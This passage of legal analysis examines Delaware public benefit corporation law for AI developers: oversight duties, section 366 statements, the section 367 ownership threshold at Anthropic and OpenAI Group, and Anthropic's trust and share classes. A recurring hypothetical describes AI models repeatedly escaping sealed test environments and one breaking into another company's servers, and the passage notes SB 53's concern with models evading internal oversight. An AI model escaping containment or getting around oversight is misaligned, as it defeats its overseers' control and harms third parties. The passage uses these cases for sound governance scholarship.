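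It is also arguable that companies should not have this choice. Bubb and Cohen (2026), in *Splitting Caremark's Atom*, propose a duty to keep companies within the law and would not let charters exculpate breaches of it. They reason that stockholders should not be able to waive a duty that exists partly for others' benefit. Their proposal does not cover balancing, but the same reasoning counts against section 365(c), which by default waives damages for neglecting a duty meant largely to benefit people who own no stock.

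### Whether a safety purpose makes safety a central risk

According to Bubb and Cohen, courts hearing oversight claims generally expect the company to have broken a law, and ask whether the risk of breaking it was central to the business. Even a catastrophe is usually outside the duty if the company broke no law. Bubb and Cohen's example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which followed the board's inattention to ordinary business risks.

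The importance of a risk matters mainly as evidence of bad faith. Directors can innocently overlook a minor risk, but it is hard to believe that they forgot one their company depends on, so courts infer bad faith more readily when the risk was central.

A safety purpose in the charter could support that inference. Anthropic's charter, quoted in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), commits the company to developing AI "responsibly" and for humanity's lasting good. A director who joined the board under that charter could hardly claim to have considered dangerous models a minor concern. The clause might also widen the test of a risk's importance. Bubb and Cohen find that courts measure importance by the company's own stake in the risk, in terms that protect stockholders. A PBC has purposes besides making money for stockholders, so a court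 could reasonably count a threat to the public benefit as well.

However, purpose clauses may be too general to set any standard. Anthropic's does not mention testing, containment or reports to the board, and its word "responsibly" rules out little beyond recklessness. MPower's mission of helping international students does not show which reports the directors of a lending company should read. Goldblatt's complaint that a diffuse mission gives courts no benchmark for balancing applies equally to monitoring.

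The objection is good if the stockholder wants the clause to define an adequate reporting system. It is weaker if the stockholder uses the clause only to show that directors knew safety mattered, because the subject of the clause is enough to show that. A court could look elsewhere for the details. Stanford Law School suggests the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. The framework is voluntary, and a board that ignores one of its recommendations has not necessarily failed in its duty, but the framework is evidence of what the industry considers normal.

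The clause may add little at a leading AI developer. Stanford Law School argues that if self-improving AI underlies all of a company's products, one failure could spread to every product at once, so the risk is central regardless of the charter, though it concedes that no court has yet held this. The clause would matter more at a company with many other businesses, whose directors could more plausibly say that AI safety had not seemed important.

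A purpose clause does not help a stockholder meet the other requirement, a broken law. Bubb and Cohen are writing about external law, such as criminal and regulatory statutes, so neglecting the public benefit would not qualify merely because it breaks section 365(a). Section 365(c) would also govern a claim based on section 365(a), since the only violation would be a failure to balance.

Lawyers seem well aware of the requirement. In November 2026, Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* covered a derivative suit against the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent and an ordinary corporation. The stockholder alleges that the company misled the public and unlawfully trained its models on creative works, images and voiceprints. These claims are about lawbreaking, and the same directors would be much harder to sue for failing to monitor a model that was dangerous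 but legal.

### The statement to stockholders

Section 366 contains the only reporting rule specific to PBCs. At least every two years, the company must give its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it materially affects. The statement must include:

- the objectives the board has set for promoting them;
- the standards the board has adopted to measure progress;
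- objective facts, based on those standards, about the company's success in meeting the objectives;
- an assessment of that success.

The board itself must set the objectives and standards, so directors must give the subject at least some attention. The company must also collect the facts. If a developer's board adopts a standard such as "the number of times a model reached the internet during a sealed test", somebody in the company must count those events. The published figure would show that the company had a way of collecting the information, but it would not show that directors saw it more than once in two years.

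A poor figure could also matter in a later lawsuit, because directors who approved a statement reporting a dozen escapes could not easily deny knowing about them. A statement that never mentions containment would give a stockholder a reason to request the board's papers under the inspection right that Cook criticized MPower's stockholders for not using.

But the board chooses what to measure. A developer could set advancing safety research as its objective, use the number of published papers as its standard, report that it had published forty and conclude that it was doing well. This statement would have all four parts but no information about whether the developer's models escape. Section 366 does not require an outside check, nor does it require the company to disclose how often the board receives safety reports, who prepares them or what the directors do in response.

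The statement is required only every two years, which is a long time in AI development, and it goes only to stockholders. A charter or bylaws can partly fix this by requiring more frequent statements, publication, or an outside standard or certification. The outside standard would probably help most, because it would limit the board's freedom to pick flattering measures.

### A board that hears nothing about escapes

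A hypothetical listed PBC develops AI. Its charter has a safety purpose like Anthropic's and an exculpation provision. The company tests new models in sealed computer environments, and models escape nine times in a year. Engineers close each gap and record it, and the chief scientist reads the records. Nobody tells the board, which has no safety committee, has never put containment on its agenda and receives no regular reports about it. In the tenth escape, a model breaks into another company's servers. The developer pays $300 million in compensation and penalties, and a stockholder sues the directors on its behalf.

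The stockholder has a better chance of damages with an oversight claim, which would have to allege that the directors made no attempt to set up a reporting system. The nine earlier escapes do not count as warning signs that the directors ignored, because the board never learned of them. The company's records would support the claim, since they would show no committee, no reports and no discussion, much as in the Blue Bell case. The claim would be far weaker if the board had a security committee that received reports on outside hackers but overlooked escaping models, because a flawed system still counts as an attempt.

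The stockholder would then need to show that the directors knew they were failing in their duty. The purpose clause would help, as would any unanswered email in which a manager suggested briefing the board.

The last obstacle is that an oversight claim needs a broken law. In 2020, attackers used software updates from SolarWinds to get into the networks of thousands of its customers, including federal agencies. The Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight suit against SolarWinds' directors in 2022 because the stockholders had not alleged specific facts showing bad faith. Stanford Law School concludes from the case that lawyers should present AI safety to a board as a legal obligation rather than a business risk.

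California's SB 53 makes that easier. It requires developers of the largest models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that models get around internal oversight, and to send the state periodic summaries of their risk assessments. If the imaginary developer had neglected those obligations and its directors had no means of finding out, they would be closer to Blue Bell's directors than to SolarWinds', and the claim could well survive a motion to dismiss. If the escapes, however frightening, broke no law, the claim would probably fail.

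The chief scientist may be more exposed to liability than the directors. The Delaware Court of Chancery held in 2023, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, that officers also owe a duty of oversight. The chief scientist read about nine escapes and reported none of them, so a stockholder would not have to infer that this officer had seen the warnings. The safe harbor in section 365(b) mentions only directors, so an officer might not be able to use it.

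If the stockholder met the ownership threshold, they could bring a balancing claim on the same facts. They would argue that the directors approved a testing schedule without knowing what the tests might do to other people, and so could not have weighed those people's interests. This claim would not depend on whether the escapes were legal, because section 365(a) protects the interests of people materially affected even if no other law does.

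The directors would answer that approving the schedule was a decision and that the safe harbor protects it. They had read about its cost and commercial value, but not about the danger to outsiders. Cook's opinion does not settle whether ignorance of one interest is enough to make a decision uninformed. Even if it is, and the safe harbor does not apply, the stockholder must still prove a breach under the ordinary rules. Gross negligence would be a breach, but exculpation covers it. Exculpation does not cover bad faith, but section 365(c) prevents a failure to balance from counting as bad faith unless there was a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. If neither exception applies, the directors would not have to pay damages for the $300 million loss.

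The remaining remedy is a court order, such as one requiring the board to set up regular reports. After a public disaster, the company would probably have done so already. The order would be more useful before the tenth escape, when there was no loss to recover and perhaps no broken law. A stockholder who noticed that the company's section 366 statement had no measure of containment could inspect the board's papers, find that directors heard nothing about containment, and sue for an order while the escapes were still harmless. That stockholder would need enough shares and would have to care about the danger before it had harmed them.

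## The ownership threshold for suing

Section 367 of the Delaware Code sets a minimum holding for stockholders who sue to enforce the balancing requirement. The minimum depends mostly on whether the company is listed on a stock exchange. At a company as valuable as Anthropic, it is about $30 billion of stock before listing and $2 million afterwards.

### How the threshold works

The plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the corporation's outstanding shares. If the shares trade on a national securities exchange, $2 million of stock is enough when that is less than 2%. The $2 million threshold, which does not rise with inflation, therefore applies to every listed company worth more than $100 million.

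Stockholders can pool their holdings to meet the threshold. A hundred people with $20,000 of stock each could together sue a large listed PBC, though none could sue alone.

The plaintiffs must meet the threshold on the day they file. At a listed company this depends on that day's share price, so an accident that gives a stockholder reason to sue can also leave them below the threshold. If the bad news halves the price, a stockholder whose shares were worth $3 million is left with $1.5 million, which is too little to sue alone.

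Section 367 also keeps the other rules for derivative suits in force. One of them, section 327, requires the plaintiff to have owned stock at the time of the events in dispute, or to have received it later by operation of law, such as through inheritance, but does not specify how much. Together, the two sections seem to let someone who held a single share when the board acted buy enough to meet the threshold before filing. They would not let a company harmed by an AI model buy its first shares after the accident and bring a derivative suit over it. The court's own rules also apply, including the one about asking the board to act first.

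### The 2020 amendment

The threshold dates from the original PBC statute of 2013 but was narrower then. Under the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), the earlier version of section 367, stockholders with the same minimum holding "may maintain a derivative lawsuit" to enforce section 365(a). This wording did not expressly bar smaller holders from bringing suits that were not derivative.

The gap mattered because stockholders can also sue directly, over an injury to themselves rather than to the corporation. A stockholder with a few shares might have asked a court to stop a merger because the board had never considered the public benefit, and argued that section 367 did not apply to a direct suit. The section now forbids "any individual, derivative or any other type of action" to enforce the balancing requirement unless the plaintiffs own enough stock.

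The Delaware General Assembly's *HB 341* (2020) made the change. The bill passed the House 40 to 1 and the Senate 21 to 0, and the governor signed it on July 16, 2020, the day the new section 367 took effect. According to the official summary, the bill was meant to "clarify" that any lawsuit to enforce balancing requires the minimum holding. "Clarify" suggests that lawmakers thought the old text already meant this, although a small stockholder with a direct claim could reasonably have disagreed.

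The same act let an ordinary corporation become a PBC with a majority stockholder vote instead of two-thirds. It also added the rule in section 365(c) that a failure to balance is normally not bad faith. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status as Welcoming* (2020) explains that Delaware was already less demanding than many other states. Those states had rules such as compulsory outside evaluations, a designated "benefit director" or public annual reports. The 2020 act made the PBC form easier to adopt and safer for directors, but it left fewer people able to enforce a PBC's mission.

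### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). At that price, a stockholder needs 24,097 shares to reach $2 million. The 980 million shares in the offering could be divided into more than 40,000 holdings of that size.

The required holding would have been worth far more a week earlier. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and 2% of that is $30 billion, or about 360 million shares. To own that much, an investor would have had to buy more than a third of the offering. Listing therefore cut the value of the holding needed to sue roughly 15,000-fold. These figures are approximate because the reported valuation may include shares that the company has not yet issued.

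The number of shares needed to sue depends on the stock price. When Anthropic's stock reached $98.85 on the morning after the company announced its training delay, 20,233 shares would have been enough. If the price fell to half the offering price, a stockholder would need 48,193.

A pension fund, a university endowment or a well-paid early employee could easily meet this test. So could an investor who thinks Anthropic spends too much on safety, and Section 367 applies the same rule to both kinds of plaintiff.

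### OpenAI Group and its large holders

OpenAI Group is not listed, so its stockholders need the full 2%. The company filed confidential draft listing papers in June 2026. It has since postponed the listing to the first half of 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report of December 1.

OpenAI's last completed funding round, in March 2026, valued the company at $852 billion, so 2% was worth about $17 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI is still trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which would make 2% worth $25 billion. An investor who bought the entire round would own about 1.6% of the company, too little to sue alone.

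Small investors have no realistic chance of reaching the 2% threshold by pooling their shares. Verdict reported that individuals invested about $3 billion in the March round through banks. Even if all of them joined the same lawsuit, their shares from that round would total about 0.35% of the company.

The public evidence on who owns 2% is imperfect. Longport's *Leaked OpenAI Equity Structure* describes a shareholder table that circulated online in April 2026, which OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed as authentic. Other reports allow a partial check of the table. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit as jury unanimously rules his claims were filed* gives the two largest stakes after the October 2025 restructuring, and Outlook Business' *SoftBank Completes $41 Bn OpenAI Investment, Takes Roughly 11% Stake* gives SoftBank's. For the other two holders, the size of their 2026 investments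 at the $852 billion valuation gives a rough estimate of their stakes.

| Holder | Stake in the leaked table | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 26.79% | 27% after the restructuring |
| OpenAI Foundation | 25.8% | About 26% after the restructuring |
| SoftBank | 11.66% | Roughly 11% after a $41 billion investment |
| Amazon | 4.66% | $15 billion at first, or about 1.8%, with $35 billion more on conditions |
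| Nvidia | 3.47% | $30 billion, or about 3.5% |

Microsoft, the Foundation and SoftBank comfortably meet the threshold, and Nvidia very probably does. If Amazon has paid in only the first $15 billion and owns no other stock, it falls slightly short and would need another stockholder to sue with it. The first two percentages in the leaked table may be too high, because new investors' money should have diluted the older stakes, but both holders would still meet the threshold after losing nine-tenths of their stakes.

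Perhaps five organizations can sue alone to enforce OpenAI Group's balancing requirement. If the company goes public at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the minimum stake needed to sue will fall from $25 billion to $2 million, and thousands of investors may qualify.

### Whether an oversight claim needs the threshold

One share is enough to bring an ordinary derivative suit. Whether stockholders below the threshold can sue directors for failing to monitor a danger therefore depends on whether that claim counts as an action "to enforce the balancing requirement". No court appears to have decided this. The question did not come up in the MPower case, where the plaintiffs owned nearly 30% of the common stock.

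A small stockholder would first argue that the oversight duty comes from the duty of loyalty, not from section 365(a). A stockholder who sues over a missing reporting system is enforcing that older duty and need not mention balancing.

The wording of section 365(b) supports this argument. Its safe harbor covers any decision "implicating" the balance requirement, whereas section 367 covers only actions "to enforce" it. Lawmakers amended both sections in the same act and kept the difference. A lawsuit can involve a decision that affects the balance without seeking to enforce the balance. The phrase "any other type of action" does not change this, because it widens the forms of lawsuit that section 367 covers, not the duties.

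It would also be strange if a company could avoid oversight suits by small stockholders by adopting a public purpose. If Blue Bell had been an unlisted PBC and subject to the threshold, a stockholder with 1% could not have sued over the board's neglect of food safety, though the same person could have sued over it at an ordinary ice cream company.

The directors would reply that a complaint about poor monitoring at a PBC is really a complaint about how the board balanced cost against safety. The 2020 amendment was meant to cover any such lawsuit, and it would achieve little if plaintiffs could avoid it by relabeling their claims.

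The MPower decision gives the directors some support, because Cook applied the PBC rules even though the stockholders presented an ordinary claim about a bad price. But Cook was applying the safe harbor, which uses the broader word "implicating", to a decision the committee had actually made. A missing reporting system may not involve a decision.

The small stockholder has the better argument where the claim concerns lawbreaking that cost the company money, since that claim would exist even if the company had no public benefit. If the complaint is mostly about danger to the public, the directors' argument is stronger. Quoting the charter's safety purpose helps to show that directors knew the risk was central, but the more the complaint relies on that purpose, the more it looks like an attempt to enforce the balancing requirement. A careful plaintiff would probably base the claim itself on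 the broken law and the company's loss.

Depending on the answer, a plaintiff at Anthropic needs to own either $83 or $2 million of stock. The answer also determines whether an employee with a few shares of OpenAI Group can sue its directors for failing to monitor, or whether only a few very large investors can.

### Why eligible holders may not sue

A stockholder who meets the threshold can sue but has very little financial reason to, because money from a derivative suit goes to the company. A person with $2 million of stock in a company worth $1.5 trillion owns 1/750,000 of it. If the directors had to pay the company $300 million, that person's share of the gain would be about $400.

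Lawyers often solve this problem in ordinary derivative suits by working for a portion of the money recovered. Balancing suits are less attractive to them, because section 365(c) usually prevents damages where the charter exculpates directors. A court can award fees for a reform such as a new board committee, but the lawyers take a greater risk for a payment that is likely to be smaller.

Suing for the mission can also cost the plaintiff money. Suppose a stockholder wants a court to make a developer spend $1 billion on containing its models. If the developer were OpenAI Group, Microsoft would bear about $270 million of the cost through its stake of about 27%. If it were Anthropic, a holder of $2 million of stock would bear about $1,300. Under the 2% rule, the only stockholders who can sue over an expensive precaution are those who would pay the most for it. Listing the company's shares lets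 smaller stockholders sue, and some of them may care more about the mission than about their small share of the cost.

OpenAI's large investors have further reasons not to sue. IFR's *OpenAI secures US$110bn as Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank go all-in* (2026) reports that Amazon's investment is part of a deal that strengthens its position as a supplier of computing power to OpenAI, and that Nvidia's came with a commitment from OpenAI to buy more of its chips. Both companies sell more when OpenAI trains and runs more models. They might sue if a safety failure threatened the value of their OpenAI stock, but they are unlikely to sue over a profitable product that puts third parties at risk.

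The OpenAI Foundation is the exception among the large holders because its purpose is charitable. But it chooses OpenAI Group's directors, and some of them sit on the Foundation's board, so it would be suing its own appointees. Because it could replace them without going to court, it would hardly need section 367 to enforce the mission, and it would not use the section if it had lost interest in the mission.

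Those with the strongest reason to sue are mostly outsiders, such as Hugging Face, who have no legal claim over how directors balance competing interests. The first decided case, MPower's, was about money rather than the mission. This is only one case, but the incentives give little reason to expect the next to differ.

### The threshold as a filter

The best reason for a threshold is that the balancing requirement is vague. Almost any decision by an AI developer disappoints somebody whose interests the board must balance. If owning one $83 share were enough to sue, an opponent of AI could sue over every release and an impatient investor over every delay. A competitor could buy a share and sue to distract the board. Even weak suits cost money to defend, and companies sometimes pay to settle them. Directors who expected to be sued whatever they decided might advise against becoming a PBC.

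A minimum holding makes such suits less likely, since plaintiffs with a substantial stake lose something if the litigation damages the company. But the threshold is a crude filter because it measures wealth rather than the merit of the claim. Courts can already reject weak cases early, using tools such as the safe harbor and the rule about asking the board first, and these tools worked quickly enough against MPower's well-funded stockholders.

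Many other states have adopted, with variations, a model law that instead requires complaints about a company's mission to be brought in a special lawsuit called a benefit enforcement proceeding. In recent versions of the model, holders of 2% of a class of stock can bring one, and so can a single director, holders of 5% of a parent company, or anyone given the right by the company's articles or bylaws. The company does not have to pay damages for failing to pursue its public benefit, so the usual remedy is a court order to pursue it.

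Under those rules, a director who lost a vote on safety could take the matter to court, and a developer could give the same right to an independent safety organization. Section 367 has no such options, and a Delaware charter probably could not add them, because the section bars every balancing suit in which the plaintiffs own too little stock. The model is stricter than Section 367 in one respect, because it has no $2 million alternative for listed companies. To sue under the model, stockholders of a company as large as Anthropic would usually need billions of dollars of stock.

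Delaware's 2% rule works tolerably at the small private companies that make up most of the field. At a startup worth $10 million, 2% is $200,000, which one early investor might easily own. The rule works badly at a private company worth $852 billion, where 2% is about $17 billion and nearly everyone is barred from suing, however strong their case. Delaware could fix this by extending the $2 million alternative to unlisted companies. Courts would then have to value shares that do not trade, but a recent funding round would often provide a price.

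## Anthropic's trust and founder share

A stockholder who meets the ownership threshold still has to persuade a judge to change anything at the company. Anthropic tries to protect its mission more directly, by controlling who sits on its board. Because it has no parent charity to appoint the directors, a trust and the seven co-founders share that power, and other stockholders have very little of it.

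### Five classes of stock

In its registration statement of October 26, 2026, Anthropic described five classes of common stock. Class A and Class N carry a share of the profits, and the other three carry only voting rights.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
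| **N** | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| **T** | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the board | No |
| **F** | A company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| **E** | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

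General matters include the election of any director the trust does not choose. The trust fills four of the board's seven seats and the general vote fills three, according to Zinner, who used the final prospectus from November. Zinner also notes that one of the trust's four seats carries an additional approval requirement. Class F holds a majority of the general vote, so the founders can fill the other three seats by themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust and the founders together choose every director.

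The founders' power does not depend on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that new stock cannot dilute the Class F share, and that a founder could give away 98% of their own stock and still have a say in how the Class F share votes. Each founder has pledged to give away 80%. The Class F share ends once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days, while Class T has no expiry date.

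Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, a status for listed companies in which one holder or group has most of the votes for directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 27, attributes the status to the trust's power over the board. The status exempts Anthropic from some ordinary requirements, including the requirement to have an independent nominating and governance committee. The company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on that committee.

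### Who could replace a director who neglected safety

If an Anthropic director read several reports that models were escaping from their test environments and did nothing, who could remove that director would depend on who had chosen them.

The trustees can remove any director they elected, without a lawsuit or proof of bad faith. On October 7, 2026, those directors were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post based largely on the company's charter. Liddell and Narasimhan were the only members of the board's safety and risk committee when KSL described it later that month, so the trustees could replace the whole committee if it stopped doing its job.

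They could not remove Dario or Daniela Amodei. Common stockholders filled the Amodeis' seats before the listing, and the general vote presumably fills them now. Both Amodeis are members of the founders' company, which controls that vote. If four of the seven founders agreed that one of them had neglected safety, the Class F share would decide the outcome. If no majority of the founders agreed, the share's votes would be split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

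Public investors may not decide the vote, because the founders also vote their own Class A stock. The founders hold about 240 million shares each, or nearly 1.7 billion together. Anthropic put at most 1.13 billion shares into the public offering, including the extra shares its underwriters could buy.

The trust can act indirectly against a chief executive who neglects safety, because it elects most of the board, and the board can dismiss the chief executive. The directors it elects could remove Dario Amodei as chief executive, though not from his board seat, much as OpenAI's directors briefly removed their chief executive in 2023.

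To do that, the trust has to keep its board seats filled. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not filled the vacancy by October 7. That left the trust with three of the six directors. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties, except in a vote where the chief executive had a conflict of interest. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would therefore have had the deciding vote on most questions that divided the trust's directors from the rest. loops reasonably thought the trustees should fill the vacancy sooner.

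Once the Class F share ends, ordinary stockholders will get a real say over the seats that the trust does not fill. But the board will then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, and Delaware's default rule lets stockholders remove directors from such a board only for cause. A company worried about hostile buyers getting its technology has good reason to want this, though the same rule would also help a negligent director stay.

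### A trust without beneficiaries

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds its share for a purpose, whereas most trusts hold property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees misuse it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explained the arrangement in 2023 on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The trust's purpose matches the company's. Trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and with concern for the people it materially affects. In effect, they have a balancing duty about as vague as the directors'.

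The company picked the first trustees, and trustees have chosen their successors since then. Zinner reports that they do so by majority vote, for one-year terms with no limit on renewal, and that they must give advance notice to the nominating and governance committee. The notice requirement doesn't give the committee a veto, but it does let a co-founder who sits on that committee learn early who is about to join the body that oversees the company.

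Five people can serve at once. In October 2026 there were four:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety, and the trustees' careers fit that description. Trustees with these backgrounds may be very good at choosing directors, but they would probably need outside advice to judge whether a director had misread a technical report about an escaped model.

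The registration statement expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic expects them to concentrate on extreme events, for example by making sure the company's leaders have reason to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed to market first. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, goes further and describes a trust that can block important decisions.

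That probably overstates the trustees' power. In the charter, loops found a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. To stop the transfer, the trustees would have to work through the directors they elect. Those directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders and need not follow the trustees' instructions, and if they refused, the trustees could only replace them.

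Trustees also depend on the company for information. Under the 2023 terms, they can ask for whatever they reasonably need, but the company can refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

If the trustees neglected the mission, the company could sue to enforce the trust under the 2023 terms, and so could groups of stockholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough. Neither has an obvious incentive to defend safety, because the company's directors include people whom the trustees are supposed to keep in check, and stockholders would lose money if the trustees gave up profit. If the holding period still applies, investors who first bought in November 2026 would have to wait before suing.

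Morley and colleagues mention no role for an attorney general. Attorneys general supervise charitable trusts, whereas the Delaware provision that Morley and colleagues cite covers trusts with noncharitable purposes. An attorney general could argue that "the long-term benefit of humanity" is a charitable purpose regardless of the trust's legal label, but the argument looks weak because the trust's purpose also includes the company's pursuit of profit. An attorney general could still sue Anthropic for breaking the law, as California's has sued OpenAI, but probably could not sue the trustees for failing to carry out the trust's purpose.

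### Who can overrule the trust

Older accounts of how to overrule the trust are no longer reliable. In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to change its terms, two of which required the trustees' consent. The third was a vote by a supermajority of stockholders, which they called "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. The required supermajority would grow over time. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post about an earlier charter, also reports voting thresholds for changing the provisions on the trust.

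By early October 2026, the charter itself gave stockholders no way to override the trust. It allowed Class T to be converted into ordinary stock only if the trust agreed. loops inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

Mowshowitz reads the later registration statement as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The employees' Class E stock seems to matter here. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described that stock as a planned tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

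If Mowshowitz is right, the override described in the registration statement lets the company's insiders overrule the people meant to oversee them, whereas the 2023 failsafe protected investors from the trustees. Outside investors could hardly use the override alone, because they cannot outvote the Class F share. The founders would need the support of people who work for them, many of whom may have joined because of the mission and could refuse. That provides some protection, but less than a veto held by somebody outside the company.

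Anthropic has also considered what happens if the Class T share passes to someone who is not bound by the mission. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Those provisions presumably hold directors to the balancing requirement, which leaves a board a lot of freedom, as the MPower decision showed.

### When guardians do too much

Fried and Reiter call people like Anthropic's trustees "self-appointed mission guardians". Guardians can override investors, and nobody outside their group can replace them. A company also cannot tie their pay to results, because benefit to humanity is too open-ended to measure. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may go too far and cause "double trouble", harming both the investors and the mission.

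Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a separate Ben & Jerry's board controlled by independent directors who would choose their own successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect the brand's integrity and its "social mission", while Unilever kept control of operations and finance. For about twenty years the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

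In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Customers boycotted Ben & Jerry's and Unilever, several US states sold their Unilever securities, and lawsuits followed in two countries. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. The directors' attempt to end the Israeli company's sales led Unilever, in 2022, to give that company everything it needed to continue them permanently.

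Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's failed attempt to dismiss its chief executive in 2023. They conclude that investors should be wary of guardians they cannot remove, and that few companies will choose to have such guardians in future. In May 2026 they suggested that Anthropic had so far avoided this pattern, perhaps because a supermajority of stockholders could remove its guardians, a power they call a "kill switch". They concede that this power makes trustees less able to protect the public, because the trustees know that investors can dismiss them.

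Two failures among three companies is a small sample, and the Ben & Jerry's case may not support the lesson. Unilever's investors suffered, but the mission failed because Unilever found a way around the directors, who controlled neither operations nor finance. That could equally be a reason to give guardians more power. Anthropic has no parent company that could reverse its board's decision. Its trustees make no business decisions, so they could start a dispute like the one over Israel only by appointing directors willing to have it.

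The argument for a kill switch also assumes that investors control it. If the founders and employees now control it, investors have lost much of their protection while the trustees can still be overruled, an arrangement with most of the drawbacks of both designs. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Fried said that a governance arrangement "has to work for the long term" and that people should imagine less congenial successors to those now in charge. That is good advice about the founders as well as the trustees, because three remaining founders are enough to keep the Class F share in existence.

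### When guardians do too little

Most critics expect guardians to be too weak. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, which gives this view its name, argues that a company with a social mission drifts toward profit because the people it cannot do without want profit. The chapter calls employees who hold stock "superstakeholders" and argues that they will care more about the value of their shares than about the mission. It concludes that the drift may be "inevitable".

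Other scholars whom Fried and Reiter cite add to the list. Roberto Tallarita points to the huge sums that AI companies need from investors, and Gad Weiss to the leverage of large technology partners and of founders whom a company cannot do without. None of these people needs to win a vote to have influence, since an investor can decline to fund the next round and an engineer can leave.

Anthropic has some protection against the first kind of pressure. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the November offering and a private sale alongside it, so it does not need to please new investors soon. But it also has about $900 billion of contractual commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and about $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 30. The company owes this money whether or not it releases a model, so a director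 who wanted to hold one back for a year would have to explain how to pay it.

Amazon and Google hold 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock after the listing but have no general vote. Anthropic's suppliers do, however, have contracts that govern when the company can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner cautions that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

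The founders also have an interest in the share price. At $83 each, 240 million shares are worth about $20 billion, and a founder who gave away 80% of them would still have about $4 billion. The pledge weakens the personal motive for profit, but a founder who wants to give away as much as possible also has a reason to want a high price.

Both dangers are possible, but Anthropic's trustees seem less likely to wreck the company through excessive zeal than to reappoint sensible directors every year while it slowly takes on more risk. The trustees have no authority over strategy, they left a board seat empty for about five months, and the founders may be able to overrule them with the employees' help.

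Anthropic's training delay of November 2026 is some evidence against drift, but the share price rose on the news, so stockholders sacrificed little. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), expects the real test to come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly. Kreps wonders whether American developers will reconsider their safeguards as competition from less restricted Chinese models grows.

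Competition also limits what guardians can achieve, even if they do their job perfectly. Fried and Reiter argue that if only one or two companies have guardians, others will rush to take the profitable opportunities those companies decline. Good trustees could stop Anthropic from doing something dangerous without stopping anyone else from doing it.

### What outside stockholders can still do

Lichtenberg quotes the registration statement's warning that holders of Class A stock "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". These holders cannot vote out a director who ignored safety reports. If they proposed a quarterly report to the board on escaped models, the founders could defeat the proposal even if every other stockholder supported it. A large protest vote might embarrass the directors but would not bind them.

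Stockholders' rights to inspect the company's records and to sue do not depend on winning votes. A stockholder may need only one share to bring an oversight suit, though no court has settled the point. The ownership requirement for a balancing suit under section 367 is based on stock rather than votes, so Amazon and Google could bring one with their Class N shares.

The trust makes a derivative suit harder in one respect. To sue without first asking the board to bring the claim, a stockholder must show that at least half the directors could not have considered that request impartially. On a full board of seven, that means four. Even if the stockholder showed that the three directors elected by the founders' vote were too close to the founders, at least one director chosen by the trust would also have to be shown unable to be impartial. Judges may well regard the trust's directors as independent,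 because trustees with no financial interest in the company selected them. The safety and risk committee would also help the defense if it meets regularly and keeps good minutes. Boeing's board had no safety committee when stockholders first sued, but the one it set up in the settlement helped to defeat the second suit in 2026.

If a stockholder won a lawsuit against a director, the court might award damages to the company or order the board to set up a reporting system. But the trust or the founders, not the stockholder, would fill any empty seat.

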